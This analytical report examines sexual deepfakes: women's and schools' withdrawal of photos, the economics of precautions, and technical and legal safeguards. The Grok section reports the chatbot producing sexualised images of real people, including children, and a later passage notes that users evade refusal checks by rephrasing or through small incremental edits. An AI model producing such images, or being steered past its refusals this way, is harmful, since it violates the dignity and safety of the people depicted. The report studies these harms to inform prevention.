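The figure for every profession is higher than the overall figure, possibly because women with several public roles hold back more than others and are counted more than once. Women could choose more than one profession, so a journalist who is also an activist counts in two rows.

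Fakes can directly account for only a small part of this self-censorship. Only 6% of the women had been targets of deepfakes or other manipulated images, so even if all of them censored themselves online, they would make up about one in seven of the women who did. The question was also about reactions to abuse the women had experienced, and self-censorship often means avoiding a subject rather than withholding photos, as when a columnist stops writing about abortion but keeps her photograph at the top of the page.

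The sample averages between five and six women per country, and women who have suffered abuse have more reason to complete such a survey, so we can't apply the 41% figure to women in public life generally. The share of journalists who self-censor on social media rose from 30% in a similar 2020 survey to 45% in this one. Posetti and colleagues found the difference far too large to be chance, but their test can't rule out that different kinds of women answered the two surveys.

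Adapting can cost a person their whole salary. One journalist and community organiser wrote that she had resigned in December 2023 because she could no longer cope with the pressure, and that she was living on rice porridge.

The UN Women survey has no men for comparison, but a German study does. HateAid, an organisation that campaigns against online abuse, worked with the Technical University of Munich (TUM) to survey 1,114 politically engaged people in 2024 for its study *Angegriffen & alleingelassen* ("Attacked and left alone"). Two thirds were politicians, and most of the rest were activists. The results are not representative, according to the study.

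| Result | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Had experienced digital violence | 63% | 53% |
| Of these, limited their use of social media afterwards | 66% | 53% |
| Of these, had considered leaving politics altogether | 22% | 10% |

Multiplying the rows gives rough shares of everyone surveyed. About 42% of the women and 28% of the men had suffered abuse and then cut back on social media, while about 14% of the women and 5% of the men had suffered abuse and thought of quitting. Women were only slightly more likely than men to experience abuse, so most of the difference in thoughts of quitting comes from how the two groups responded to it. The abuse itself also differed, as nearly a quarter of the affected women had received threats of sexual violence, compared with 3% of the men.

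These figures provide little evidence about fakes in particular, because they cover every kind of online hostility and most of the attacks concerned people's political positions. People who thought about leaving also did not necessarily leave, although one federal politician told the interviewers that she was going to resign.

### Legislators

A member of parliament can't keep her face private, because the office comes with an official portrait. In July 2026 Shultz searched for the names of 5,872 members of national parliaments in the EU on 160 websites known for deepfake pornography, celebrity leaks or covert pictures of women. The search linked 138 women and nine men to these sites, or about one in 14 women and one in 500 men. After adjustment for age, seniority and other factors, the odds of being linked to the sites were 33 times as high for women as for men.

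According to Tech Times UK's *Deepfake Porn Targets 138 EU Women Politicians* (2026), sexual depictions of 38 of the 138 women were live online. Others appeared on "gateway" pages, which place a politician's biography and ordinary photographs beside links to nudify tools. A gateway page may never lead to a fake, but it saves visitors from having to look for a picture.

Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, repeated the search for all 720 members of the European Parliament, using a longer list of sites. They found 46 women, about one in six of the women in the Parliament, and four men. Eight members, all women, had live sexual depictions.

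The two searches covered nearly every member, so sampling is not a problem. But Shultz and colleagues could find only what Google had indexed. They would have missed a fake in a closed chat group, and might also have missed men whose blackmailers never published anything.

Among women in the national parliaments, ministers and party leaders were more exposed than their junior colleagues, so a woman can reduce her risk by turning down promotion. In the HateAid study, 49% of the women who had experienced abuse said they at least sometimes considered avoiding positions that attract a lot of it, compared with 30% of the men. If they do avoid them, voters lose potential candidates without knowing it. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes sexualised attacks on women in public roles as designed to deter them from taking part. A woman who declines a ministry for fear of such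 attacks has been deterred, even if she stays in parliament.

### LGBTQ people

LGBTQ people report more image abuse than others, both in the ten-country survey by Umbach and colleagues and in RMIT's results on sexual extortion. Neither source shows how they adapt. If they weigh the benefits of sharing against the privacy risks, as the privacy calculus assumes, they could decide to share less or to carry on as before.

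A fake picture of a gay man with another man could reveal his sexuality to a family he hasn't told, and proving that the picture is fake wouldn't help much once his father starts asking questions. This gives him a strong reason to hide his face. But a young lesbian in a small town may need a visible profile to meet people like herself, so she could lose more by hiding than a straight classmate would. Researchers would need to ask about both the risk of being outed and the loss of contact. The average change across all LGBTQ people could look small if some had withdrawn completely and others had decided that they would lose too much by withdrawing.

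### Parents and schools

Parents and schools decide whether to post pictures of children. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) works to remove child sexual abuse images from the internet. Its *New guidance for parents and carers* describes how a criminal gang took pupils' pictures from a British school's website, used AI to make more than 100 sexual images of the children, and demanded money to keep them offline. The IWF helped stop anyone from uploading the images.

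In May 2026, child safety experts and Britain's National Crime Agency advised schools to remove identifiable pictures of pupils from their websites and social media, or to consider not using such pictures at all (The Guardian, 2026, *UK schools should remove pupils’ online photos as AI blackmail threat grows*). A law firm soon reported a "significant spike" in worried schools (Lucas, 2026, *More schools fear blackmail over pupil images posted online*). By September, two in five head teachers in a survey said they had dealt with the misuse or manipulation of pupils' images or an attempt to blackmail someone with them (Lucas, 2026, *Two in five heads deal with manipulated pupil images*). "Misuse" could cover much milder things than a fake nude, so this is not the share of schools that have dealt with synthetic intimate images.

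Highfield School in Hampshire has removed photos of identifiable children from its website and social media and is changing how it photographs pupils, according to the Alton Herald's *Liphook school removes children’s photos over online safety fears* (2026). HIAS, the county's advisory service for schools, suggests photographing hands using equipment or views over a pupil's shoulder. It also tells schools to review consent forms, amend several policies, train staff and plan how to respond to blackmail. Each task is small, but if a new consent form takes each family five minutes, parents at a school with 600 families would spend 50 hours in total, not counting the time needed to chase missing forms.

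Schools also lose a way to celebrate pupils' achievements and attract new families, as the law firm Birketts' *School photography in an AI world* notes. A school may show a county medal winner only from behind, whether the pupil is a girl or a boy. This is fairer between the sexes than leaving girls to withdraw on their own. But removing pupils' faces doesn't protect adult staff, and teachers' portraits are often on the same website. UK Safer Internet Centre's *Schools given advice on image safety* (2026) warns that criminals can target staff in the same way.

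Parents received similar advice in July. The Guardian's *UK parents warned over posting images of children* (2026) reports that the National Crime Agency and the IWF recommended private accounts or a "close friends" group. Most families would probably lose little by following this advice, since grandparents could still see the pictures. A three-year-old loses almost nothing, and at 13 she may be glad that nobody can find pictures of her in the bath. Parents who earn money from pictures of their children would lose more, though it isn't obvious that this loss should count for much.

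### Who could avoid the harm most cheaply?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should generally make whoever could avoid an accident most cheaply pay for it, because that party then has a reason to prevent it. Suppose that all the fakes in the town with 1,000 girls come from one image app. Its maker could prevent nine tenths of the harm by spending £5,000 a year to block them.

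| Who takes precautions | Cost of precautions | Remaining harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | £0 | £50,000 | £50,000 |
| Every girl goes private | £20,000 | £20,000 | £40,000 |
| The app's maker blocks fakes | £5,000 | £5,000 | £10,000 |
| Both | £25,000 | £2,000 | £27,000 |

If the maker owes the girls nothing, it has no financial reason to spend £5,000, so the girls go private at a total cost of £40,000. If the law requires the maker to pay for the harm, the maker will spend £5,000 to avoid paying £45,000. The girls can then reopen their accounts, because going private would save each girl only £3 and still cost her £20.

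The person who makes a fake could prevent the harm even more easily, by not making it. But he may be anonymous, abroad or 14 years old, and a law that can't reach him gives him little reason to stop. Shultz and colleagues therefore want to impose duties on companies the law can reach, such as app stores, payment providers and web hosts. Henry similarly supports an Australian proposal that would require online services to prevent foreseeable harm. Both recommendations follow Calabresi's logic if these companies can prevent the harm as cheaply as the imaginary app maker, though neither depends on it.

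Making schools responsible for adapting is more awkward. Tes' *How schools can avoid liability over the misuse of their photos* (2026) gives them a lawyer's advice on protecting themselves when outsiders misuse their pictures. It takes less work for a school to take down 500 portraits than for 500 families to each ask for removal. But a school that fears a lawsuit has a reason to remove even pictures that pupils and parents would happily keep, since the school would have to pay any damages but the pupils would bear the loss of the pictures.

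Calabresi's rule assigns precautions to whoever can take them at the lowest cost, regardless of guilt. If blocking fakes cost the company £100,000 and going private cost each girl 10p, the rule would leave the precautions to the girls, although they had done nothing wrong. Anyone who still thought the company should pay would have to argue from fairness.

### Sensible advice or misplaced blame?

People who recommend caution can accept all of this and still say that the girls need protection now. Lawmakers may take years to act, and in the meantime each girl in the example is £10 a year better off for going private. Taking this precaution doesn't excuse the offenders, just as locking a bicycle doesn't excuse thieves. Keeping quiet about the risk would leave the least informed families the most exposed, and young children can't make the choice for themselves. The National Crime Agency and the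 IWF stressed that they were not telling parents how to behave, so they seem aware of how their advice might sound.

Critics reply that people treat advice as a rule and then blame those who break it. Some evidence for this comes from when the usual advice was not to take nude pictures. RMIT University reports that in research from 2017, more than 70% of respondents agreed that "people should know better than to take nude selfies in the first place", and 81% thought that sharing such a picture without permission should be a crime. At least half of the respondents must have agreed with both statements, so people can want to punish the culprit and still find fault with the victim.

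If people were officially advised not to show their faces online, nearly every victim of a fake would have gone against that advice, so many more victims could be blamed. The blame could also be weaker, because people may hesitate to condemn a woman for posting a holiday photo when they have posted many of their own. In the experiment by Eaton and colleagues, people already placed some blame on victims of fakes made from ordinary pictures, but nobody has tested whether official advice increases that blame.

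Another objection is that crime figures don't measure what people give up to protect themselves. If the number of fakes falls because enough girls have disappeared from public view, a minister can still announce that the problem is shrinking. Shultz and colleagues want regulators to judge success by prevention instead of by how much material platforms take down. This is better, but it wouldn't distinguish a town where apps refuse to make fakes from one where girls have stopped showing their faces. Regulators would also have to measure what the girls gave up.

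The bicycle comparison also fails for people who can't take the advice. A cyclist who locks her bike can still ride it the next morning, but a politician who followed advice to hide her face would have to give up her job.

The advice is a reasonable stopgap for most other people. Whether it shifts blame depends a good deal on who gives it and who has to do the work. Highfield changed its own website and how it takes pictures, while South Korean schools left the work to the girls, according to one teacher. A school could give boys and girls the same warning together, and begin by explaining what will happen to any pupil who makes a fake.

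## How much protection comes from withholding photographs

In the imaginary town of 1,000 girls, each girl believed that going private would cut her expected harm from £50 a year to £20. A real girl who expected the same 60% reduction could be quite wrong. Going private only stops people who would have copied her picture from her public account. How much it helps depends on where the makers of fakes get their source photographs and what they do when they can't get the one they wanted.

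### Where the pictures come from

Nobody seems to have counted how many source photographs come from public accounts, friends' posts, staff pages or private chats. A count should be possible, because tools that make fake nudes usually leave the face and background unchanged, so many victims could recognise the original and say where it had been shared. Most of the evidence comes from individual cases.

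For *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*, Flynn, Powell and colleagues interviewed ten people in Australia who had made and shared sexual fakes, and 15 victims. One perpetrator, whom they call Eugene, took pictures from his ex-partner's Facebook page after a break-up. He probably had other pictures of her, but he avoided any "that could be traced to me". Even a former partner may therefore prefer pictures that many people could have copied, and may hesitate if he has only those sent to him alone.

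A victim identified as Lincoln ended a video call after refusing to undress for the caller, who then turned a shirtless photo from his Facebook page into a fake nude and demanded money. Zainab, another victim, received fakes of herself after a friendly video call with a woman she had met on Facebook. The blackmailers may have taken her picture from the call, in which case deleting old posts would not have helped her.

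Surveys reveal more about who makes fakes than about where the pictures come from. Fowler reports that nearly one in five American teenagers had made AI sexual content or knew someone who had, and that nearly two thirds of this group said it involved a friend, an ex or a classmate. The share among all fakes is probably lower, because a teenager is more likely to hear about a fake of a classmate than one of a stranger.

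Gossip can't explain a similar result among adults. *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a survey of 7,231 people in Australia, Britain and the United States, about 3% of whom admitted making, sharing or threatening to share sexual deepfakes, most often of current or former sexual partners. Döring and Le (2026) report that victims who appear in social media discussions often belong to the perpetrator's close social network.

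But not everyone who knows a girl has pictures of her. A former boyfriend probably has dozens, while a boy two years above her at school may have only what she posts. A private account might stop the schoolmate, so the share of offenders who know their victims is not the same as the share it would fail to stop.

### Grok on X

The Grok episode is the clearest case of people altering a photo directly from the public post it appeared in. In December 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI added image editing to Grok, its chatbot on Musk's social network, X. A user could reply to a woman's photo and ask Grok to put her in a bikini. Grok would post the result in the same thread, where her followers could see it. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that users made 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including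 23,000 of children.

An abuser previously had to find a tool, get a picture, make the fake in private and then post it somewhere. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, point out that a single public reply could do all of this, without the abuser having to know the woman or even save her photo.

Fontana and colleagues used ten accounts to check Grok's public replies at random times between February 19 and March 27, 2026. They collected about 2 million conversations and could analyse 50,041 in which Grok had produced an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as likely abuse, and a human annotator checked each one. The annotator confirmed that in 1,526, or about 3% of the conversations analysed, a user had asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and Grok had supplied it. In 57 of these, the user claimed to be the person in the picture, so some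 may have been consensual.

This works out at about 41 confirmed cases a day in a sample of Grok's public output, so the true number was higher. The study covers only the period after X announced limits on Grok's image editing in January, so it can't show how common such requests were at the December peak.

| What Fontana and colleagues found | Share |
|---|---|
| Conversations that targeted one person | 85.9% |
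| Targets who appeared feminine | 80.9% |
| Targets labelled content creators | 25.1% |
| Targets labelled celebrities | 23.9% |
| Targets labelled private individuals | 22.7% |
| Requests for more revealing clothing or more exposed skin | 60.4% |
| Requests for a sexualised outfit, such as a bunny costume | 54.1% |
| Requests to remove clothing or increase nudity | 42.2% |

The last three rows overlap because many users asked for several changes. They also confirm that dressing modestly offers little protection.

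The labels for people's roles are much less reliable than the figures for gender. An AI model assigned them, and only 52% of the labels that people checked were correct. The model mostly confused private individuals, content creators and people in the "other" category with one another. Fontana and colleagues consider 22.7% a conservative figure for private individuals because the model may have put some of them in other categories, but it could also have labelled some content creators as private.

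The study doesn't report how many source photographs were already on X and how many were attached by the person making the request. This breakdown is the most important information for judging how much withholding photographs protects people. If most were already on X, many women could have avoided the abuse by restricting their accounts, but if users mostly attached pictures from elsewhere, even a woman who had never joined X could have been a target.

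Still, a private account would probably have protected an ordinary woman on X from strangers who picked her because they saw her photo. It would have done much less against people who request fakes on 4chan, an anonymous forum. Cui and colleagues studied a board there where some users request fakes and others make them. They found 16,876 requests over 41 days in early 2026, three quarters of them for fakes of people who were not celebrities.

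Cui and colleagues conclude that users predominantly target people in their own social circles, but their data don't quite establish this, because they counted influencers as celebrities only above 10,000 followers. A woman with 300 Instagram followers would be a non-celebrity even if the requester had never met her. The rules set by some makers of fakes are better evidence. One accepted only "IRLs", meaning people from real life, and ruled out celebrities and, apparently, Instagram pictures. Others wanted the woman's name and her relationship to the requester. A requester with a picture of a colleague at the office party could meet all of these conditions, however carefully she had locked her accounts.

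### The risk added by each photograph

Suppose that a woman has n photographs available, and that somebody finds and misuses each one with probability q in a given year, independently of the others. Each photograph escapes misuse with probability 1 − q, so all of them escape with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Her risk of at least one fake is therefore

R = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each of a person's n photographs has an independent chance q of being misused in a given year, the last one added raises their yearly risk by q(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹. With 100 photographs and a q of 0.02%, the yearly risk is about 2%, and each photograph adds about 0.02 percentage points. Deleting 90 of them would cut the risk by about 90%. Advice to post less relies on this reasoning, which fits reasonably well when the person misusing the photographs is a stranger scrolling through X.

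It fits badly when the offender has already chosen his victim. He doesn't come across photographs one at a time and decide whether to misuse each. He wants a fake of her, goes looking, and stops when he has one usable picture. Let t be the probability that somebody decides to make a fake of her, and f the probability that he can find any particular photograph. Her risk is then

R = t × [1 − (1 − f)ⁿ]

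If he already has his own picture of her, her risk is t no matter what she deletes. The table uses invented numbers (q = 0.02%, t = 2% and f = 50%) so that all three women start with the same risk.

| Photographs still available | Strangers come across photographs by chance | A stranger has chosen her and searches | A classmate has chosen her and has a picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
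| 10 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 0.02% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 2.0% |

Deleting nine tenths of her photographs nearly solves the problem in the second column but barely helps with the one in the third. Against a determined stranger, almost all the benefit comes from removing the last few pictures. These are also the hardest to remove, because they tend to be on an employer's staff page or in a friend's wedding album.

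Even the second column overstates the protection, because photographs on one account are not independent. Someone who finds one holiday picture can usually see the whole album, so deleting half of it wouldn't halve the chance of finding a picture. The number of pictures still matters to someone who wants to adapt an image model to one person, which takes about 20 pictures. The remaining pictures might also be too blurred or badly lit to give a convincing result.

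A real woman faces all of these people at once, so withdrawing her photos can at most remove the risk from those who depend on pictures she controls. In the imaginary town, going private costs each girl £20 a year, so it is worthwhile only if it prevents more than 40% of her £50 of expected harm. If classmates and former boyfriends with their own pictures cause three quarters of that harm, going private saves her at most £12.50 and leaves her at least £7.50 worse off.

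### Deleting, locking, hiding and narrowing

The main ways of withholding photos stop different people. The table covers the case where the classmate follows her account but hasn't yet saved anything from it.

| Precaution | A stranger | A classmate who follows her | A former partner with saved pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting old posts | Stops him if no copies remain elsewhere | Stops him if no copies remain elsewhere | No effect |
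| Making the account private | Stops him, except for any picture still visible on the profile | No effect unless she removes him | No effect |
| Posting only to close friends | Stops him | Stops him if he isn't on the list | No effect |
| Hiding her face in new posts | Stops him if he can't find her face elsewhere | Little effect, because he can photograph her himself | No effect |

If a girl with 400 followers from school makes her account private, she still shares her pictures with most of the people who know her name and might want to embarrass her. A close friends list protects her more because she has to choose who is on it, but it can go out of date. A boyfriend she adds may later become an angry ex who still has access.

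Deletion is the only one of the four that deals directly with old public pictures without shutting anyone out of the account. It can't remove copies other people have saved, so it works best before anyone has a reason to target her. A 13-year-old who has never had a public account is therefore in a much better position than a 25-year-old who deletes ten years of posts.

A fake is harmful because people recognise the person in it, so hiding the face in photos can protect against it. But a single portrait elsewhere online can remove that protection. A woman who hides her face on Instagram is still easy to fake if her LinkedIn profile shows it.

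Schools that still show pupils' faces can leave names out of captions. Putting a child's full name on a picture increases the risk, according to guidance quoted by Eastern Eye. A blackmailer who has a face but no name will find it harder to work out whom to threaten, although the school's name may be enough if he wants to blackmail the school. Leaving out names won't hinder a classmate, who already knows them. Pupils lose much less when their names are left out than when their photos are taken off the website.

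These precautions may also deter some people by making fakes more trouble to produce. In the survey Hedrih describes, people who made fakes most often said they wanted to experiment with the technology or show off. Several perpetrators interviewed by Flynn and colleagues remarked on how easy making the fakes had been. Someone acting on idle curiosity might give up or pick somebody else if he had to ask a mutual friend for a picture and explain why he wanted it.

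### Fewer fakes or different victims?

If hiding one girl's pictures leads an offender to target another girl instead, the first girl is safer but the number of fakes stays the same. Criminologists call this displacement. How likely it is depends on why the offender wants the fake. Eugene wanted revenge on one man, so a fake of somebody else would have been useless to him, whereas a blackmailer who wants money can target someone else.

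In Hedrih's account of the survey, 22% of those who made fakes said they wanted to destroy the target's reputation. They are unlikely to switch to a different victim. People who were experimenting with the technology would presumably be more willing to switch, and people who were showing off might need a victim whom their friends would recognise, such as another girl in the same class.

Suppose 100 people in the town each make one fake a year, choosing at random among the 1,000 girls. Half of the girls then hide their pictures so well that nobody can use them.

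| What the offenders do when they can't find a picture | Fakes per year | Fakes per 100 girls who are still visible |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has hidden yet | 100 | 10 |
| They all give up | 50 | 10 |
| Half choose another girl | 75 | 15 |
| They all choose another girl | 100 | 20 |

The girls who hide their photos are equally safe in the last three rows, so they can't tell from their own experience whether they have prevented any abuse or only shifted it to others. To find out, researchers would have to count the fakes made of everyone else.

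Nobody appears to have done this, but the requests on 4chan suggest that displacement could be substantial there. Cui and colleagues could match only 3,814 of the 16,876 requests (23%) to a finished fake. If half the requests had disappeared because the women's pictures were unavailable, the makers could still have produced 3,814 fakes by answering 45% of the rest. The true response rate was probably higher than 23%, because the face recognition used for matching would have missed unclear faces. Even so, the supply of willing makers seems to have limited output more than the supply of photographs did.

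Automated tools have no such queue, so the number of fakes depends on what their users want. On X, nine users accounted for 309 of the 1,526 confirmed cases, an average of about 34 each in just over five weeks. Fontana and colleagues don't report whether these users targeted the same people repeatedly. If they were choosing from whatever photos appeared in their feeds, one woman withholding hers would hardly have reduced the number of fakes they made.

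Some offenders target everyone they can, and in those cases withholding photographs does reduce the number of victims. Fowler mentions a case in Iowa in which boys used an undressing website on roughly 50 classmates. If the boys targeted every girl whose picture they could get, a girl with no available picture would have been spared without another girl being targeted in her place.

Offenders can also take their own pictures. IWF analysts have seen offenders discuss using hidden cameras to film real children and turn the footage into AI videos. Most people who would copy a photo from Instagram would presumably not use a hidden camera. But a pupil can photograph a classmate with an ordinary phone, and if fewer girls post pictures, more boys may take their own.

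Where displacement does happen, the new targets will be girls who have never heard the advice and people who can't easily hide their photos, such as a make-up artist who needs customers or a politician with an official portrait. In the last row of the table, the 500 girls who hide their photos give up a total of £10,000 worth of fun and contact a year, and the number of fakes in the town stays the same.

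## What technical and legal safeguards achieve

If a girl hides her photographs, an offender may pick another girl instead. A technical safeguard is a measure in a model, app, platform or image file that stops people from making or spreading abusive images. It can protect all of these girls. For example, a tool that blocks a boy from undressing one classmate in a photo will also block him from undressing another. But he can look for a different tool, so a safeguard's effect depends on both how well it works and how many people get around it.

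### Training data, models and refusals

Image models learn to draw naked bodies from pictures of them, so developers can try to prevent this by leaving such pictures out of the training data. The 2019 nudify program couldn't produce male nudes because its programmer had trained it only on pictures of women, which suggests that leaving pictures out can work. The method is less reliable with very large datasets. Ding and colleagues cite research that found pornography in general-purpose image collections, and other research in which models could produce sexual images of children even after developers had filtered the data.

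Filtering gives little protection once a developer publishes a model for download, because other people can train it further and restore what the developer left out. Platforms can refuse to host these retrained models. Civitai, a site where people share image models, banned models of real people in spring 2025, but journalists then found that users had copied more than 5,000 models to another platform. The ban probably made these models harder for newcomers to find without taking them out of circulation.

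A company that runs a model on its own servers has more control, because it can check the wording of a request, the uploaded picture and the finished image, and refuse at any of these points. Users can get around checks on wording by rephrasing. Checks on the finished image avoid that problem, but a bikini picture that a woman posted herself may look just like one that a stranger made with a chatbot. Users can also reach a sexualised picture through a series of small edits, none of which looks alarming on its own. Fontana and colleagues therefore recommend safeguards that check the whole conversation.

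Some tools refuse requests more often than others. Ding and colleagues cite a WIRED investigation that found people using ChatGPT and Gemini to edit photos of clothed women to show them in bikinis. Most of the face-swap apps that Daffalla and colleagues tested failed to stop sexual fakes.

### The restrictions on Grok

On January 9, 2026, after users had made a wave of sexualised images with Grok, X restricted the chatbot to paying subscribers. This may have deterred some people, since paying makes users easier to identify. But Ding and colleagues report that journalists found people who didn't pay could still reach the same model by other routes, including Grok's website. According to an audit of 43 incidents, cited by Fontana and colleagues, X was now earning money from the feature without having dealt with the danger.

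The restrictions did not end the abuse. Fontana and colleagues' sample begins about six weeks later and contains abusive images from throughout the five-week study.

It is much harder to tell whether the restrictions reduced the abuse. Fontana and colleagues have no comparable sample from December, and they analysed only conversations in which Grok produced an image, so their data exclude outright refusals. If Grok received 100 abusive requests and refused 90, the data would look the same as if it had received ten and refused none. The estimate of 3 million sexualised images in 11 days can't serve as a baseline either, because it covers all of X, while the later study counted cases in a sample whose share of the total is unknown. X could settle this by publishing how many abusive requests Grok received and refused each week.

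Outside pressure continued after January. The European Commission opened a formal investigation of X, and NBC News reported in April that Apple had threatened to remove Grok from its app store.

### App stores, search, advertising and hosting

If a tool's makers won't add safeguards, other companies can still make it harder to find. Ding and colleagues cite a 2026 Tech Transparency Project count of 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress women in photos. People had downloaded them more than 705 million times, presumably often for other purposes, and the apps had earned $117 million, part of which went to Google and Apple. The two companies removed dozens of them after press coverage, and by June, searches using ISD's terms no longer found nudify apps in either store.

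Search engines have done less. ISD found links to nudify tools on the first page of results from Google, Bing and Yahoo. Forty-seven US state attorneys general asked the three companies in 2025 to steer users away from such tools and display warnings.

Advertising rules have not fully stopped the promotion of nudify tools either. Meta prohibits adverts for these tools, but ISD found that advertisers posted one such advert more than 600 times for British users of Facebook and Instagram between April and July 2025. On X, 3,674 accounts posted links to one tool more than 7,000 times in about six months.

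Based on ISD's traffic figures, visits to the ten most popular nudify sites would fall by 31% if search engines, social media and display adverts all stopped leading people to them and nobody found another way in. The fall might be larger in the long run, because some people who now go straight to a site must have first heard of it through a search or an advert.

Hosting companies can do more, because a site can't run without them. An audit cited by Ding and colleagues found that Amazon and Cloudflare served 62 of 85 nudify sites. In May 2025 the best-known site for sexual deepfakes, with more than 650,000 users, closed permanently after a service provider withdrew its service. Many of the site's early members had come from a community that Reddit banned in 2018, so its users may well move to another site.

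None of this affects someone who runs a freely available model on their own computer. ISD notes that measures by platforms and payment companies largely do not reach such users.

### Filters for one's own photographs

People can also alter their own pictures before posting them. The best-developed filters of this kind work against facial recognition. Recognition software turns each face into a list of numbers and calculates how far apart two lists are:

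D = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a and b are the lists for two photographs. If the distance D is below a set threshold, for example 0.6, the software classifies them as the same person. A filter changes the posted picture so that its distance from an ordinary photograph of the same person rises above the threshold. Suppose a man photographs a woman on a train and uses facial recognition to look for her Instagram account. The distance between his photograph and her posted picture might be 0.3 without the filter, which would let him find her, but the filter might raise it to 0.8, so the search would miss her account.

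Earlier filters meant to block facial recognition left visible marks on photos. Lagogiannis, Agnew and colleagues (2026) report in *AuraMask* that one such filter, Fawkes, had nearly a million downloads, but that few people regularly use these tools. They designed 40 filters that resemble popular Instagram effects. The new filters worked at least as well as earlier methods against open-source recognition models, and 630 people in an online study found them significantly more acceptable.

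Blocking facial recognition does not prevent manipulation, because a nudify tool can keep the face and redraw the body without identifying the person. A classmate who wants a fake of a particular girl already knows who she is. AuraMask could therefore help stop a stranger from identifying a woman, but it would do almost nothing to stop someone who already has her picture from altering it.

A filter against nudify tools would have to disrupt the model that redraws the body and survive screenshots and cropping. It would also have to work against models that don't exist yet, since nobody can update a picture that someone else has already saved. Even a perfect filter would not protect old pictures or those that friends post. But unlike withholding photographs, it would let a woman show her face.

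### Hash-matching

After removing a fake, a platform can try to stop copies from spreading. Software calculates a short code, called a hash, from the image and compares it with the hashes of new uploads. The platform keeps the hash, so it doesn't have to store the image itself. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, advises businesses to use hashing to stop removed images from reappearing, according to the National Law Review.

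Some hashes match only exact copies, so changing a single pixel prevents a match. Others still work after resizing or compression, but they can miss heavier edits and occasionally match a harmless picture. No hash list can detect a new fake made from the same source photograph. Hash-matching therefore worked better against leaks of real pictures, which are limited in number, than it does against a tool that can produce another fake in a minute. It also fails on any platform that doesn't use the list. It is unknown how many synthetic intimate images hash-matching stops, although platforms could count the uploads they block.

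### Takedown within 48 hours

The Take It Down Act, which became US law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including computer-generated ones. Since May 19, 2026, it has also required platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request, along with what the FTC calls "known identical copies". The duty covers websites, apps and online services that provide a forum for users' own content, and noncompliant platforms face a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation, according to the law firm Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026).

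The FTC (2026) has opened a website where victims can complain if a platform ignores a removal request or offers no way to make one. The agency's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), published in September, gives advice for people still waiting after 48 hours. A complaint may eventually lead to a penalty, but it isn't a quick way to get a picture removed.

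The FTC has also sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudify tools, saying that they appear to lack a process for victims to request the removal of images. The FTC didn't object to the tools themselves in the letters. A company could meet this duty by adding a form and acting on the requests, while continuing to sell fakes.

It is not yet known whether removals have become faster since May, but an earlier audit of X, cited by Fontana and colleagues, suggests that a legal duty can matter. Researchers reported sexual images as non-consensual, and X removed none of them within three weeks. When they reported images as copyright violations, which the law already gave X a reason to remove, X removed them quickly.

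Even a prompt takedown comes late, because the victim has to find out about the image before she can report it, and a fake can reach everyone in a school within hours. If a boy shows it around on his phone without posting it, there is nothing for a platform to take down.

### Laws against tools and their users

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) goes further and prohibits selling, supplying or using an AI system to make realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexual activity, without explicit consent. The ban has applied since December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

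Providers of general image tools also violate the ban if such images are a foreseeable and repeatable result and the tool lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The regulation's examples include data cleaning, refusal training and filters on prompts and outputs. To be adequate, safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. Users violate the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making such images.

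Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. A nudify business with a turnover of €1 million therefore risks a fine of at most €70,000, which its owners might treat as a cost of doing business.

The ban also excludes pictures that show neither intimate parts nor sexual activity. More of the confirmed Grok cases involved a sexualised outfit than a request to remove clothing, so much of what users did to women on X probably falls outside the ban. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, says that lawmakers rushed the ban and that companies can still export systems that are illegal within the EU. The Commission is consulting until January 8, 2027 on guidelines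 for applying the ban, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). It is too early to measure the ban's effect.

Meadows reports in *Parents and children say* (2024) that making, possessing or sharing a sexual fake of a child was already illegal in the United Kingdom in 2024, but the tools for making one were legal. ISD says newer British legislation targets both making and sharing intimate images without consent. The Online Safety Act 2023 also requires platforms to assess and reduce the risk of users sharing such images. ISD still sees gaps in enforcement, with little oversight of app stores and payment systems, and many operators are in other countries.

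Germany's justice minister, Stefanie Hubig, presented a bill against digital violence in April 2026. The May draft would punish people for making or sharing sexual deepfakes and let courts order online services to identify offenders, preserve evidence and block accounts. The German Women's Council welcomed these measures in its *Stellungnahme des Deutschen Frauenrats* (2026) but objected that prosecutors would usually act only if the victim asked them to. It also pointed out that the main offence would not cover fakes of women in underwear and that offenders can easily replace a blocked account.

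Most American state laws on such images target individuals. Of the 63 that Ding and colleagues read, only five explicitly covered technology companies. Tennessee's law applies to tools designed to make the images, while Arkansas's applies to tools that people have used to make them, if the provider lacked reasonable safeguards. The provider of a general chatbot could therefore violate Arkansas's law without violating Tennessee's.

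Police have also arrested several people for making sexual images of children with Grok, in some cases after X reported them (Masnick, 2026, *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User*). Companies can only report what people do on their servers, so this safeguard doesn't cover people who run a model at home.

### When the rules catch lawful pictures

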